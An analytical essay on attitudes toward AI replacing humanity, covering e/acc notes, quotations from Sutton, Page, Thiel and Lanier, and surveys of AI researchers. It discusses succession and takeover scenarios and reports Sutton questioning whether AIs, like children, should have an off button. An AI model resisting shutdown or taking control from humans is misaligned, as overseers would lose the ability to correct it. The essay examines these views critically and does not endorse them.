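Someone who calls two futures equally good may only mean that she can't choose between them. A test from the philosophy of value can help to distinguish the two meanings. In one of Ruth Chang's examples, a person thinks that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of jasmine tea. If the two were equal, a slightly more fragrant cup of tea that tastes better than the original would also have to taste better than the coffee, but she may well find that it doesn't. Ronald de Sousa described cases of this kind in the 1970s, Joseph Raz built an account of incommensurable values around them in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Chang developed the argument in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002).

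The same reasoning applies to futures. Let *R*′ be the value of the AI future with one small improvement. If *H* = *R* and *R*′ > *R*, then *R*′ > *H*. So anyone who accepts that the change is an improvement but can't say that *R*′ is greater than *H* did not really think that *H* and *R* were equal.

Suppose two possible futures begin five hundred years from now. In the human future, a billion people live well on Earth for a million years. In the AI future, people gradually choose to have fewer children, the last of them die peacefully in old age, and a billion conscious machines live well for a million years. Ana says the two futures are equally good. The questioner then gives every machine one extra pleasant afternoon and asks her again. If she meant what she said, she should now choose the AI future, or the human future if the extra afternoon goes to the humans instead.

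Running the test in both directions may reveal a preference that a person who calls the futures equal hasn't noticed or doesn't like to admit. She may find that an extra afternoon for the humans is enough to make her prefer their future, but that an extra afternoon for the machines never makes her prefer theirs.

| Extra afternoon for the machines | Extra afternoon for the humans | Likely attitude |
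|---|---|---|
| Chooses the AI future | Chooses the human future | Indifferent, because the futures are equally good |
| Still can't choose | Still can't choose | Undecided, or finds the futures incomparable |
| Still can't choose, or chooses the human future | Chooses the human future | Leans toward the human future |
| Chooses the AI future | Still can't choose, or chooses the AI future | Leans toward the AI future |

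Dev can't choose in either case, and the size of the improvement he would need to decide shows how undecided he is. Suppose he values the human future at 100 and the AI future at between 80 and 120. Improving the AI future by 1 moves its range to 81–121, which still includes 100. Improving it by 21 moves the range to 101–141, which is entirely above 100, so he can choose.

Being undecided is different from finding the futures incomparable. Dev thinks there is an answer and that he might find it if he knew more about machine consciousness. Someone else might know every fact about both futures and still see no way to rank them, just as she can't rank Mozart against Michelangelo. Raz would call such options incommensurable. Chang thinks many of them are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal. Other philosophers suspect that "better" is vague in these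 cases. All these philosophers would deny that the person is indifferent in Ana's sense.

The test can miss a lack of care, because it measures how people judge the futures. Ben may agree that the extra afternoon makes the AI future better and still not care which future comes about. The test can also mistake uncertainty for indifference. Suppose Elena values the human future at 100 and thinks the AI future is equally likely to be worth 200, if the machines are conscious, or nothing, if they aren't. The AI future's average value is 100, so if she goes by averages, a small improvement to either future will make her prefer it, as it does for Ana. But Elena would very much want to know whether the machines will be conscious. If she knew, she could choose the AI future if they will be and the human future if they won't, for an average of 150. Ana is already sure that both futures are worth 100,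 so she would gain nothing from knowing.

### "No particular allegiance"

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), the founding notes of effective accelerationism (e/acc), contains a line that reads like a statement of indifference: "e/acc has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The notes add "in contrast to transhumanism". A substrate here is the material a mind runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, published the notes in July 2022 with another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord.

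Read alone, Verdon's line is neutral between biological and silicon-based life. It means only that a future is no better for being biological, so someone who agrees with it could still strongly prefer one kind of life for other reasons. A football scout with no allegiance to any country may still fill his team with Brazilians if he thinks they play best.

The next two bullet points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* move from neutrality to a preference for a future with machine minds. The notes say, "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff) consider ourselves post-humanists", and add that consciousness and intelligence "will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates" to reach the stars. They also describe working directly on technology that speeds this up as one of the best ways to help civilization and intelligence grow. Someone indifferent between a biological future and one with machine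 minds would have no reason to speed up the change. The preference follows if a future is good to the extent that intelligence spreads through the universe, and biological intelligence can't spread very far.

The notes also describe e/acc as following the "will of the universe", meaning a thermodynamic tendency toward greater and smarter civilizations. A commenter on the notes objected by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The objection seems right, since a tendency in nature gives nobody a reason to help it along unless they also think the result is good. Verdon apparently does, so the notes contain a value judgment as well as a claim about physics.

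Still, the bullet points don't call for getting rid of humans, since machines could go to the stars while people stayed on Earth. When someone asked Verdon on X in December 2022 whether the consciousness that e/acc wants to preserve need not be human, he answered "Yes. Correct", as Torres reports in Truthdig. On a podcast the following year, he said it wasn't clear to him why humans should be the final form of living beings. Both remarks are compatible with wanting humans to survive and with not minding whether they do.

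Other members of the movement deny that they want humans gone. Torres quotes an issue of the e/acc newsletter that answers the question with "No" and lists human flourishing among its core values. Torres also quotes a post in which the investor Garry Tan says that more technology means more humans as well as more AIs. Torres suspects that such statements might be marketing, and points to a different issue that says e/acc "isn't human-centric". The denials could also be sincere, because the phrase "parts of e/acc" implies that the members don't all agree. Verdon seems to prefer a future with machine minds in space to one without them, but his statements on whether humans should be there too are closer to extinction neutralism than to wanting humans gone.

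### Is it wrong not to mind?

The anti-speciesist case for having no allegiance to humans extends an argument about animals that Peter Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and that counting a being's pain for less merely because of its species is a prejudice like racism. By the same reasoning, if a machine could suffer or be happy as we can, neither its being made of silicon nor our being human would be a reason to count its happiness for less than ours.

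This argument supports neutrality between species, but it rarely leads to indifference between futures. An anti-speciesist still has to compare how well everyone's life goes in each future, and the totals are unlikely to be exactly equal. He may agree with Shiller if the machines have better lives, but he should prefer the human future as firmly as anyone if they feel nothing. Ana would be an unusual anti-speciesist because she thinks the totals are equal.

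Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study us carefully and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans might agree and side with the aliens. Williams thought the right question to ask those humans was which side they were on. In his view, the fact that someone is human can be a reason to stand by them, and it needs no further justification, just as a parent doesn't need a theory to justify rescuing their own child first.

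Vox similarly argues that successionists compare species from a cosmic vantage point, but value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". As it stands, this argument would also justify racism, since a racist could say the same about his own race. Williams's answer was that racists usually feel they need to support their preference with claims about the other race, which turn out to be false, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason without such support. That may be true of how people argue today, but in many past societies "he's one of us" needed no support either, and it was still a bad reason to treat outsiders cruelly.

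The parent's example suggests a more modest defense. Parents may feed their own children first, but not by stealing from other people's children. Likewise, loyalty to humans could justify keeping a human future without justifying mistreating conscious machines. If such machines already existed and needed room, it might not justify keeping everything for ourselves.

On the podcast, Verdon answered the appeal to loyalty by describing loyalty as a genetically based preference that extends from family to tribe to nation and finally to "team human". He said that caring only about your own team doesn't guarantee that it will always win. That is true, but people can stay loyal to a team that is losing.

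It is harder to explain why we should care about the humans of the distant future, who will be strangers to us and perhaps quite unlike us. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, thinks there is something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. Someone who loves singing, friendship or jokes therefore has a reason to want a world that still has them. This argument provides a stake in the future without appealing to species, but it would also give us reason to accept successors who kept up the singing and the jokes.

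Indifference may not be a failing. Jan Narveson thinks there would be nothing bad about everyone choosing not to have children, and concludes that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. If letting the species end did not harm the interests of people now alive, they would have no grounds for rejecting a principle that allowed it. Torres's view is close to Narveson's, yet in Truthdig Torres writes of valuing our species and believing it should survive and flourish. These positions can be consistent, because a person can want something to last without thinking its absence would harm anyone.

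These arguments excuse indifference only to a peaceful ending. Torres notes that even most people who would like humanity to end object to suffering and early death. If machines were about to take over by force, Ana's judgment about peaceful futures would give her no reason to be calm. If Ben still shrugged, he would be failing to care about the people at his table. Chloe would be mistaken about the evidence, and how much blame she deserved would depend on how carefully she had looked at it.

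## How ambiguous quotations are put in the wrong class

Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev can explain their shrugs if someone asks. Someone reading the news usually sees only a sentence or two that a journalist picked from a longer conversation, under a headline that may overstate what was said. The reader can easily fill in the rest of the speaker's stance without noticing, and so turn a forecast into a wish or drop a condition.

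The statements of the computer scientist Richard Sutton are good practice for classifying quotations, because he has talked about AI succeeding humans at length and on the record for years. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. Headline writers have grouped him both with people who hope for human extinction and with people who don't care about it. He also calls succession inevitable, which can make him sound like a fatalist.

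### Sutton's four-step argument

In September 2025, Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him about succession to AI. Sutton replied, "I do think succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, so there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
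3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

The conclusion is about resources and power, so it predicts that ordinary humans will lose control, not that they will die out. Because it also covers "augmented humans", a world run by people with computers in their heads would fulfill the prediction, although that might not count as AI replacing humans. Shortening the sentence to "succession is inevitable" leaves out that possibility.

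Sutton calls the four steps "clear and sure to happen", but the conclusion only "sort of inevitable". The difference may just be loose talk, but how sure each step is matters. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. At 99% each, it is about 96%.

The first and fourth steps seem the most doubtful. Humanity has no consensus about how the world should be run, but countries that disagree about nearly everything have still agreed to ban particular things, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be harder, since countries would be giving up much more than they did with those chemicals. The fourth step seems doubtful because the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Sutton could reply that the gap between us and a superintelligence would be more like the gap between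 chimpanzees and us, and chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them.

Sutton's argument, whether or not it works, only shows what he expects to happen. Patel said he agreed with all four steps and the conclusion, then spent the rest of the conversation asking how to make the result good for humans. He apparently feels quite differently from Sutton about the outcome they both expect.

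### "Think positively", pride and choice

Sutton himself separates the forecast from the evaluation. After the four steps, he says the possible outcomes include good, less good and bad ones, and that he wants to ask how we should feel about them. He then encourages people to "think positively". That advice alone is weak evidence of what he prefers, since a nurse might give it to a patient about to lose a leg.

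His reasons are more informative. The first is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so finding out how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. That is a reason to be pleased with the discovery, but not to want the resulting machines in charge, just as a biologist can be thrilled to have sequenced a virus and still want it contained.

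For the second reason, Sutton asks us to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages in its history. Dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. People, animals and plants are "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. We can have children, for example, without knowing how their intelligence works. We would understand a designed intelligence, so we could alter it, and it could design others.

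Sutton's clearest value judgment in the interview is that we should be proud of giving rise to this transition, since people aren't usually proud of something merely because it is big. His description of it as a "great" stage is more ambiguous, because "great" may refer only to size. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs also began a major stage in the history of life, and a person can say so without being glad about it.

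But he also says that we could regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they are not us and be horrified, and that "it's our choice". He says he finds this puzzling, because people hold such attitudes so strongly that they hardly seem chosen. Patel objects that kinship wouldn't be much reassurance, because the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis.

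Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over what happens, including over who controls nuclear weapons. He also thought that attitudes to succession depend largely on attitudes to change, and he is open to change because he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad". But here he compares succession with the world as it is, not with a human future, which could be much better. His openness to change therefore doesn't show that he would choose succession over such a future.

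When Patel pressed him again, Sutton said that we should be concerned about the future and "try to make it good". This rules out complete fatalism, because he thinks effort can affect what succession is like even if it can't prevent it. It also counts against indifference. He then advised people to concentrate on their families and their own goals, which might sound indifferent, but his reasons were that these are easier to control than the universe, and that people who each insist on their own plan for the whole future will end up in conflict.

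Near the end, Sutton proposed that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. It fits awkwardly with his four-step argument, because it is unclear how succession can be inevitable if people can refuse it. Perhaps he means that individuals will be free to choose but the overall result is predictable. For example, every family in a mountain village may decide freely whether to move to the city, and the village may still empty. But the last families to stay will lose their school and shop without having a say in it. It is also unclear who would protect people's choice, since the first step of the argument assumes that nobody is in a position to arrange how the world is run.

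### Sutton's other statements

Sutton gave a talk called *The future of AI* at IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its abstract is so short that it is easy to misread. He writes that AI "can be viewed as" both inevitable and the universe's next big step, "in which case it should be embraced". He adds that the right spirit is one of courage, pride and adventure.

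The phrase "in which case" could refer to AI being inevitable or to its being the next big step for the universe. On the first reading, Sutton is recommending that we make the best of something we can't stop, and he might change his mind if he learned that we could. On the second, his approval doesn't depend on inevitability. The reasons he gave Patel favor the second reading, since the pride and the four stages would make as much sense if humanity could stop whenever it liked. Both readings are about embracing AI, which a person can do without embracing the end of human control, although for Sutton embracing the first seems to lead to embracing the second.

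In a speech in Shanghai that September, he apparently left out "can be viewed as". Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he described AI as the inevitable next step and repeated the call for courage and pride. He also said that people and organizations who benefit from fear of AI stoke it. So he thinks others are too worried, but his call for courage suggests that he doesn't consider AI perfectly safe.

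Sutton was more specific about relations between humans and AIs at a conference in Toronto in 2023. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He wanted us to regard some AIs as more like citizens than tools, working peacefully with people whose goals differ from theirs. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He also suggested that AIs might eventually become our "successors", that we shouldn't resist their rise, and that humans are not the final form of being.

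"Citizens" and "successors" mean different things, so a quotation containing only one of the words would misrepresent Sutton. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage with him, said that history has virtually no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That seems too strong, given how many species humans have wiped out. But Sutton agreed with him and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. He seems to have imagined a gradual and friendly succession.

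Other statements are consistent with this but add less. Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton is a fellow, says that in a 2022 keynote he set the goal of understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings. The words "or become" again leave room for people to be the successors. Maruccia reports in *Reinforcement learning pioneers harshly criticize the "unsafe" state of AI development* that Sutton and Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award, were unhappy with how AI companies apply their work. A joint complaint is weak evidence of either man's own views, and someone can think a company careless without having any view on whether AI should replace humans.

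In July 2026 Richard Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start his own laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. That month Sutton also described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where robots can explore by trial and error for months without breaking. In the Chinese text of Yicai's *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026), he says the aim is to raise robots to maturity so that they can join human society and serve it.

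A reader who knew only this interview would think Sutton wants helpful machines and a human future. But he was answering a question about care for the elderly and a shortage of teachers, so he may have been describing only the next few decades. The same interview gives 2040 as the median estimate for the arrival of general intelligence, perhaps ten years earlier or twenty years later, so robots could serve human society in 2045 and still succeed it by 2200.

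### A verdict on Sutton

The evidence best fits conditional endorsement of AI or augmented humans taking control of the future. He expects succession, thinks we should be proud of it, and spends his working life on the technology that would bring it about. But he wants it to be voluntary and doesn't think every version would be good. He isn't a fatalist, because he hasn't given up and apparently doesn't regret where he thinks things are heading. He isn't indifferent either, because he would presumably be disappointed to learn that succession will never happen.

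It is unclear how much he would give up to keep succession voluntary. He raised the idea with "maybe", late in a friendly conversation, and may have meant it as a hope rather than a requirement. Nothing he told Patel shows whether he would want the laboratories to stop if most people voted against succession. It is also hard to say whether he wants successors who were never human or would be just as happy with improved people. The case for calling him an endorser is much weaker if "replacement" means that no humans survive, because his best-known statement on that subject is a single remark to a journalist.

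### One remark, three versions

The journalist was David Price, whose essay appeared in the Wall Street Journal on October 4, 2025. Price had noticed a post in which Sutton asked, roughly, why AI shouldn't become more powerful than people if it became smarter than them. In their interview, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Price then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with it if the AIs didn't like having humans around and decided to wipe us out.

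Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He said that most species eventually go extinct, and that he could imagine a time when humans were no longer the most interesting part of the universe. After a further question from Price, he said that if it was "really true" that we were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK".

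Price brought up extinction and introduced the phrase "at peace". Sutton's answer is conditional, and he doesn't say that the condition holds. Saying that something would be "OK" also permits it without expressing a hope for it, as when a man says it would be OK for his ex-wife to remarry.

Sutton's remark is still good evidence that he has no special loyalty to the human species, but poor evidence that he wants it to end. If humans made the universe worse than it could be, then by definition some universe without us would be better, judged impartially. Sutton accepts that this would settle the matter. Bernard Williams, who thought humans could reasonably side with humans against benevolent aliens, would not have accepted that even if the condition held. The remark is also hard to reconcile with what Sutton told Patel. Being wiped out by machines is about as involuntary as change can get,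 yet he doesn't object on that ground in the answers that Price quotes.

Price put Sutton among the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", industry figures who are untroubled by the possibility that AI might push humanity aside. "Untroubled" could describe someone who endorses that outcome, is indifferent to it or has accepted it as a loss, while "cheerful" suggests they look forward to it. The group also includes Larry Page and Daniel Faggella, whose views differ from Sutton's and from each other's. The label probably describes a real mood among some AI researchers, but readers can't tell from it which stance any member of the group holds.

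Slashdot's excerpt, *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, has the word "unconcerned" in its headline. It keeps Price's question about AIs wiping out humanity but replaces his second question with an ellipsis, so two answers read as one. The nearest referent for "it" in "it would be OK" is then our no longer being the most interesting part of the universe, which is much easier to be relaxed about than extinction. The omission may have made the answer look milder, although dropping a question usually makes an answer look more extreme. The headline makes the speaker look more indifferent, because a person who says that extinction would be OK only on one condition is, to that extent, concerned about whether the condition holds.

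Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* goes further. It leaves out both of Price's questions, so Sutton seems to have brought up extinction himself. It also presents Sutton as denying that humankind is sacred, when he had spoken of human DNA. Someone can think that human DNA isn't sacred and still think that people are. Landymore does keep the "if", and his own phrase "pretty okay" is much weaker than the headline. The headline's "hoping" adds a wish that Sutton never expressed, and "secretly" doesn't fit because he was speaking to a national newspaper.

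| Version | Price's questions | Sutton's condition | What readers are likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price's essay in the Journal | Both kept | Kept | He is cheerful about it, or at least untroubled |
| Slashdot | First kept, second replaced by an ellipsis | Kept in the text, absent from the headline | He doesn't care |
| Landymore | Both left out | Kept in the text, absent from the headline | He wants it to happen |

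The same remark therefore appears under a headline about indifference in one place and a headline about endorsement in another. Both headlines refer to a group, and may be fairer to some of its other members. But a reader who remembers Sutton's name and the headline will attribute to him a stance he didn't express.

### A paraphrase printed as a quotation

Larry Page's case involves a different mistake. The phrase "natural and desirable next step" comes from Max Tegmark's summary of what Page argued in Napa Valley, but Torres's Truthdig article on the two kinds of extinction quotes it as something Page was "declaring". Torres's 2025 essay on digital eugenics also attributes it to Page, saying he "contends" it.

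Tegmark's summary may be fair, so treating it as Page's own words may not misrepresent his view, but it does make the exact wording look more reliable than it is. "Desirable" is the word that most clearly turns the sentence from a forecast into a value judgment, and nobody can tell from the summary whether Page used it. He might have said "good" or "exciting", or he might have used no such word and Tegmark chose one to describe his tone. A reader who classifies Page as an endorser because of "desirable" is relying on Tegmark's interpretation of what Page said.

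The present tense of "contends" also makes Page's argument at a party in July 2015 sound like a position he holds ten years later. Slashdot makes a smaller error by dating the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Price is more careful, at least in the passage that Slashdot reproduces, and writes that Page made a passionate argument "for the idea" that Tegmark describes. Landymore credits the recollection to Tegmark but puts quotation marks around the phrases after "he argued that", so readers could take the quoted words as either Page's or Tegmark's.

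### An answer left out

Peter Thiel's June 2025 exchange with Ross Douthat was misreported because people repeated the pause but left out what followed. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) prints the exchange in full. Douthat first asked whether AI as a route to a successor species was a fantasy, hype or a delusion, or something that Thiel worried about, and Thiel said, "Um, yeah." Douthat then said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to *endure*, and there was a long pause. Thiel answered yes when Douthat later asked whether it *should survive*.

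So Thiel hesitated over the first question and said "yes" to the second. The headline of Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive* attaches the hesitation to the second question, although in the transcript he answered it with one word. The story itself has the questions in the right order and ends with the "yes".

Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* makes the same switch and never reports the answer. Its writer, Mike Brock, instead says that Thiel paused because he was weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction against some alternative. Brock may be right, but the pause is also consistent with Thiel trying to work out what "endure" meant, or which of Douthat's several questions to answer first. Thiel's own explanation, that the question contained many others, deserves at least a mention.

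Thiel's answer is still partly ambiguous with the "yes" included, because he followed it with "But" and a wish to "radically solve these problems". Brown Political Review's *The Barbarism of Progress* quotes both the answer and the caveat, so its readers can see that he wants humans to survive and also to be transformed. Heer quotes both too, but concludes that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species. Because Heer gives the complete quotation, readers can check that conclusion against it, and they have some reason to disagree.

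Later in the interview, Thiel discussed uploading minds to computers. Torres reports him saying that he would rather have his body and didn't want "just a computer program that simulates me". Torres finds no sign that Thiel supports replacing humans with autonomous AIs. On this evidence, Thiel wants people to become something very different but still biological, so he is a poor example of someone who wants AI to replace us.

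### Unnamed people at second hand

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft and longtime critic of Silicon Valley, describes the views on successionism that he hears from others at conferences, dinners and parties, not his own. He told Vox that many of the AI researchers he meets think wiping out people would be good and that a future belonging to AI would be an improvement. Some of them, he said, don't want a "bio baby" because it might attach them to the biological world.

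If Lanier reports them correctly, these people are endorsers, but readers have only his account. In the Journal, Lanier said that such people think the rest of us have a "reprehensible mind virus" that makes us favor humans over AI. Few researchers would plausibly use those words about their own families, so the phrase is probably Lanier's sarcasm. Without the sarcasm, "get out of the way" might mean that humans should die out, give up control or just stop regulating AI so heavily.

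Lanier may also have merged several people's views into one. For example, one guest at a dinner might say that parents are biased about the future, another that AI will be wiser than we are, and a third that humanity has had its turn. Someone repeating the conversation might then say that "AI researchers" believe all three, even though none of the guests does.

Accounts of how many people hold the belief also vary. In Truthdig, Torres has Lanier describing "lots of AI researchers", and in the essay on digital eugenics, "many people working in AI". Lanier told Price that few people hold the belief but that they are in very influential positions. These accounts could all be true, since a small share of a large industry can still be a lot of people. They can't support an estimate of how common the view is.

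Anonymous reports can be more informative than this. Teslo doesn't name the laboratory employee who told her that humanity would end up permanently under an AI ruler, but she quotes him at some length. Because she included his words "not my preferred outcome", readers can tell that he isn't simply an endorser. If she had told the story as Lanier does, it might have become "people who build AI think it should rule us". Lanier's reports are still useful because he has spent decades among the people he describes. They make it likely that some researchers would welcome replacement, but they don't show who those researchers are or on what terms they would welcome it.

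### How to read a quotation

A reader can avoid most of these mistakes with a short procedure.

1. Find the original interview, talk or book, and check whether the words are the speaker's own.
2. Read the question that prompted the remark, and the answer to its end.
3. Note any conditions, and whether the remark is about work, control or existence.
4. Write down expectation, evaluation and concern separately, and leave blank whatever the speaker doesn't reveal.
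5. Only then choose a stance. "Mixed" and "cannot tell" are both acceptable answers.

Readers can easily miss a condition even when it is quoted. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as willing to sacrifice all of humanity for godlike superintelligences who care about each other and have fun, if this were "the only way, and a reliable way" to get them. Torres includes the condition but still counts him among the pro-extinctionists. Yudkowsky also wants to halt AI research, because he thinks the machines we would actually build are nothing like those superintelligences. His answer is some evidence of his values in an extreme case, but very weak evidence of what he wants today's laboratories to do.

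Applied to the people discussed here, the procedure gives these results:

| Speaker | Expectation | Evaluation | Concern | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Succession is inevitable, but its quality is open | Favorable, especially if voluntary | High | Conditional endorsement of AI in control; on extinction, permission under a condition |
| Page, as Tegmark sums him up | Digital minds will come and turn out well | Favorable to digital life | High | Leans toward endorsement; cannot tell whether he wants humans gone |
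| Thiel | Blank | Humans should survive but change radically | Unclear | Probably not endorsement of replacement by AI |
| Lanier's researchers | Blank | An AI future would be better, according to Lanier | Apparently high | Some probably endorse it; cannot tell for any individual |
| Teslo's laboratory employee | Nobody can stop superintelligence | Worse than another future, better than extinction | Unclear | Possibly fatalism |

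Critics may find it too lenient to leave the evaluation blank whenever a speaker doesn't state it, because then only frank endorsers, like Faggella, take the blame. A speaker who would like AI to replace us has good reason to say only that it will, since a forecast attracts less anger than a wish. Torres accuses transhumanists of a similar trick, opposing "human extinction" while using "human" to include whatever replaces us. Price wrote that the people he describes sometimes talk about humanity's doom in purely descriptive terms, but that their value judgments are "unmissable".

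The critics are right that a forecast can hide a preference. But a blank means that the evaluation is unknown, and reading it as "none" or "harmless" would misuse the procedure. Someone who stopped at Sutton's four steps, for example, would have only a forecast. The procedure led to his value judgment because it includes reading the rest of the interview, where he talks about pride. It can also catch Torres's redefinition, since its third step is to ask what exactly the speaker expects or wants to survive.

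Evasion can also be evidence of endorsement, within limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of the people who forecast replacement privately want it, and that 80% of those who want it would dodge a direct question, compared with 30% of the others, who might be shy or have a cautious press office. Out of a hundred forecasters, sixteen endorsers and twenty-four others would dodge, so a dodge raises the probability that someone is an endorser from 20% to 40%. A second dodge would raise it to 64% if the answers to the two questions were independent within each group. The true figure would be lower, because someone who dodges one question out of shyness is likely to dodge the next for the same reason. Repeated evasion therefore justifies growing suspicion, but it isn't enough to support a headline claiming that someone is "secretly hoping" for replacement.

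A suspicious reader who wrongly accuses a regretful forecaster of wanting humanity gone can also help the people who do want that. The forecaster can truthfully deny it, and real endorsers can then point to him as a victim of hysteria. A journalist does better to ask again in plainer words, as Douthat did. If someone says only that AI will succeed us, she could ask, "If we could prevent that without giving anything up, would you want us to?" If the reply is that humanity must of course survive, she could ask whether a world with no biological humans would count as survival.

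## What surveys and text coding can separate

Unlike a journalist, who can ask another question when an answer is unclear, a pollster has to plan follow-up questions in advance, because it is impractical to call a thousand people back to find out what they meant by "yes".

### Why different stances produce the same yes

If a pollster asks, "Would it be acceptable if AI replaced humans?", an endorser can say yes out of hope, a fatalist out of resignation, and an indifferent person because they have no objection. Someone who would hate to see humans go can also say yes because they think a future humanity would be entitled to make way for machines.

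We therefore learn little from the total. In each of two countries, 30 people in every hundred could say yes. In the first, 24 of the 30 might be endorsers, three fatalists and three indifferent. In the second, two might be endorsers, 14 fatalists and 14 indifferent.

Something like this may have happened in a 2025 poll for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. According to 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*, 41% of young adults favored using AI systems in government policymaking. That is partial control by AI, not the replacement of humans. Donald Kendal, who directs a center at the institute, thinks many of these people see existing institutions as so broken that AI could hardly do worse. If he is right, their support reflects despair about government more than enthusiasm for AI. But that is his interpretation, and he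 considers the result dangerous. Asking respondents whether they would still want AI involved if their government worked well could have tested it.

Indirect questions are no easier to interpret. In an older poll discussed by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, people heard that machines may become smart enough to control humans. This made 57% of them less likely to support further AI research and 22% more likely. Some of the 22% may like the idea of machines in control, while others may fear it and want more research into preventing it. The remaining 21% could be indifferent, undecided or unmoved by a possibility they had already considered.

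Support for regulation doesn't show which attitude someone holds either. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that three quarters of American adults want strong regulation of AI development. Faggella might agree with them, since he wants to delay replacement until the successor is worthy, while a fatalist who dreads replacement might see no point in regulating.

### What the AI Impacts survey measured

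The best-known survey of AI researchers mostly measures their expectations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in the fall of 2023, after similar ones in 2016 and 2022. The survey's forecasts are now three years old, but its questions still illustrate what we can and can't learn from a probability.

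The researchers asked respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the version of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave a probability of at least 10%. An endorser, a fatalist and someone who works on preventing extinction could all answer "30%". The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who thinks disempowerment is likely and extinction nearly impossible can give the same number as one who fears only extinction.

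Another question comes closer to measuring evaluation. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then assign probabilities to long-run impacts on humanity ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

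The researchers used human extinction as their example of an extremely bad outcome. Most people would agree, but Shiller wouldn't if the successors had much better lives than ours. Suppose he gave a 40% chance to a peaceful extinction that made way for such successors. He could put the 40% under "extremely bad", because of the example, and look like a pessimist, or under "extremely good", because of his own view, and look like someone who expects humans to flourish.

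The questions about concern have a similar gap, because they measure whether respondents think concern is warranted but not whether they feel any. More than half the respondents thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, such as the spread of false information. Ben, who takes no interest in anything that happens after his death, could agree that people ought to worry without worrying himself.

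Grace and colleagues worded their questions carefully, and their results show why wording matters. They asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two milestones sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The form of the question also made a difference. For tasks, people asked to name the year when the probability would reach a given level put the 50% point 17 years away, while people asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. If experts' forecasts in their own field can change this much with how a question is asked, a layperson's first thoughts about human extinction could easily change more.

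### Tegmark's reader poll

Tegmark thought people should ask what they want to happen, rather than passively asking what will happen as if the future were already decided. The poll that accompanied *Life 3.0* therefore asked readers whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrives, and which of the book's twelve futures they preferred. He published a breakdown of the first 14,866 people's answers in *Superintelligence survey* (2017).

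These respondents chose to take part, and many had presumably read the book or heard about it, so they may not resemble the public. If people who find machine successors exciting are twice as likely to take such a poll, they will be overrepresented however many people answer.

The twelve futures are more useful than a single question about replacement because they distinguish several kinds of it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly describes each one, and the table groups them by what happens to humans.

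| What happens to humans | Futures in the poll |
|---|---|
| AI takes their place | Descendants, Conquerors |
| They die out before building superintelligence | Self-destruction |
| They live under an AI that rules them or limits what they can do | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Gatekeeper, Zookeeper |
| They live alongside cyborgs and uploaded minds | Libertarian Utopia, Egalitarian Utopia |
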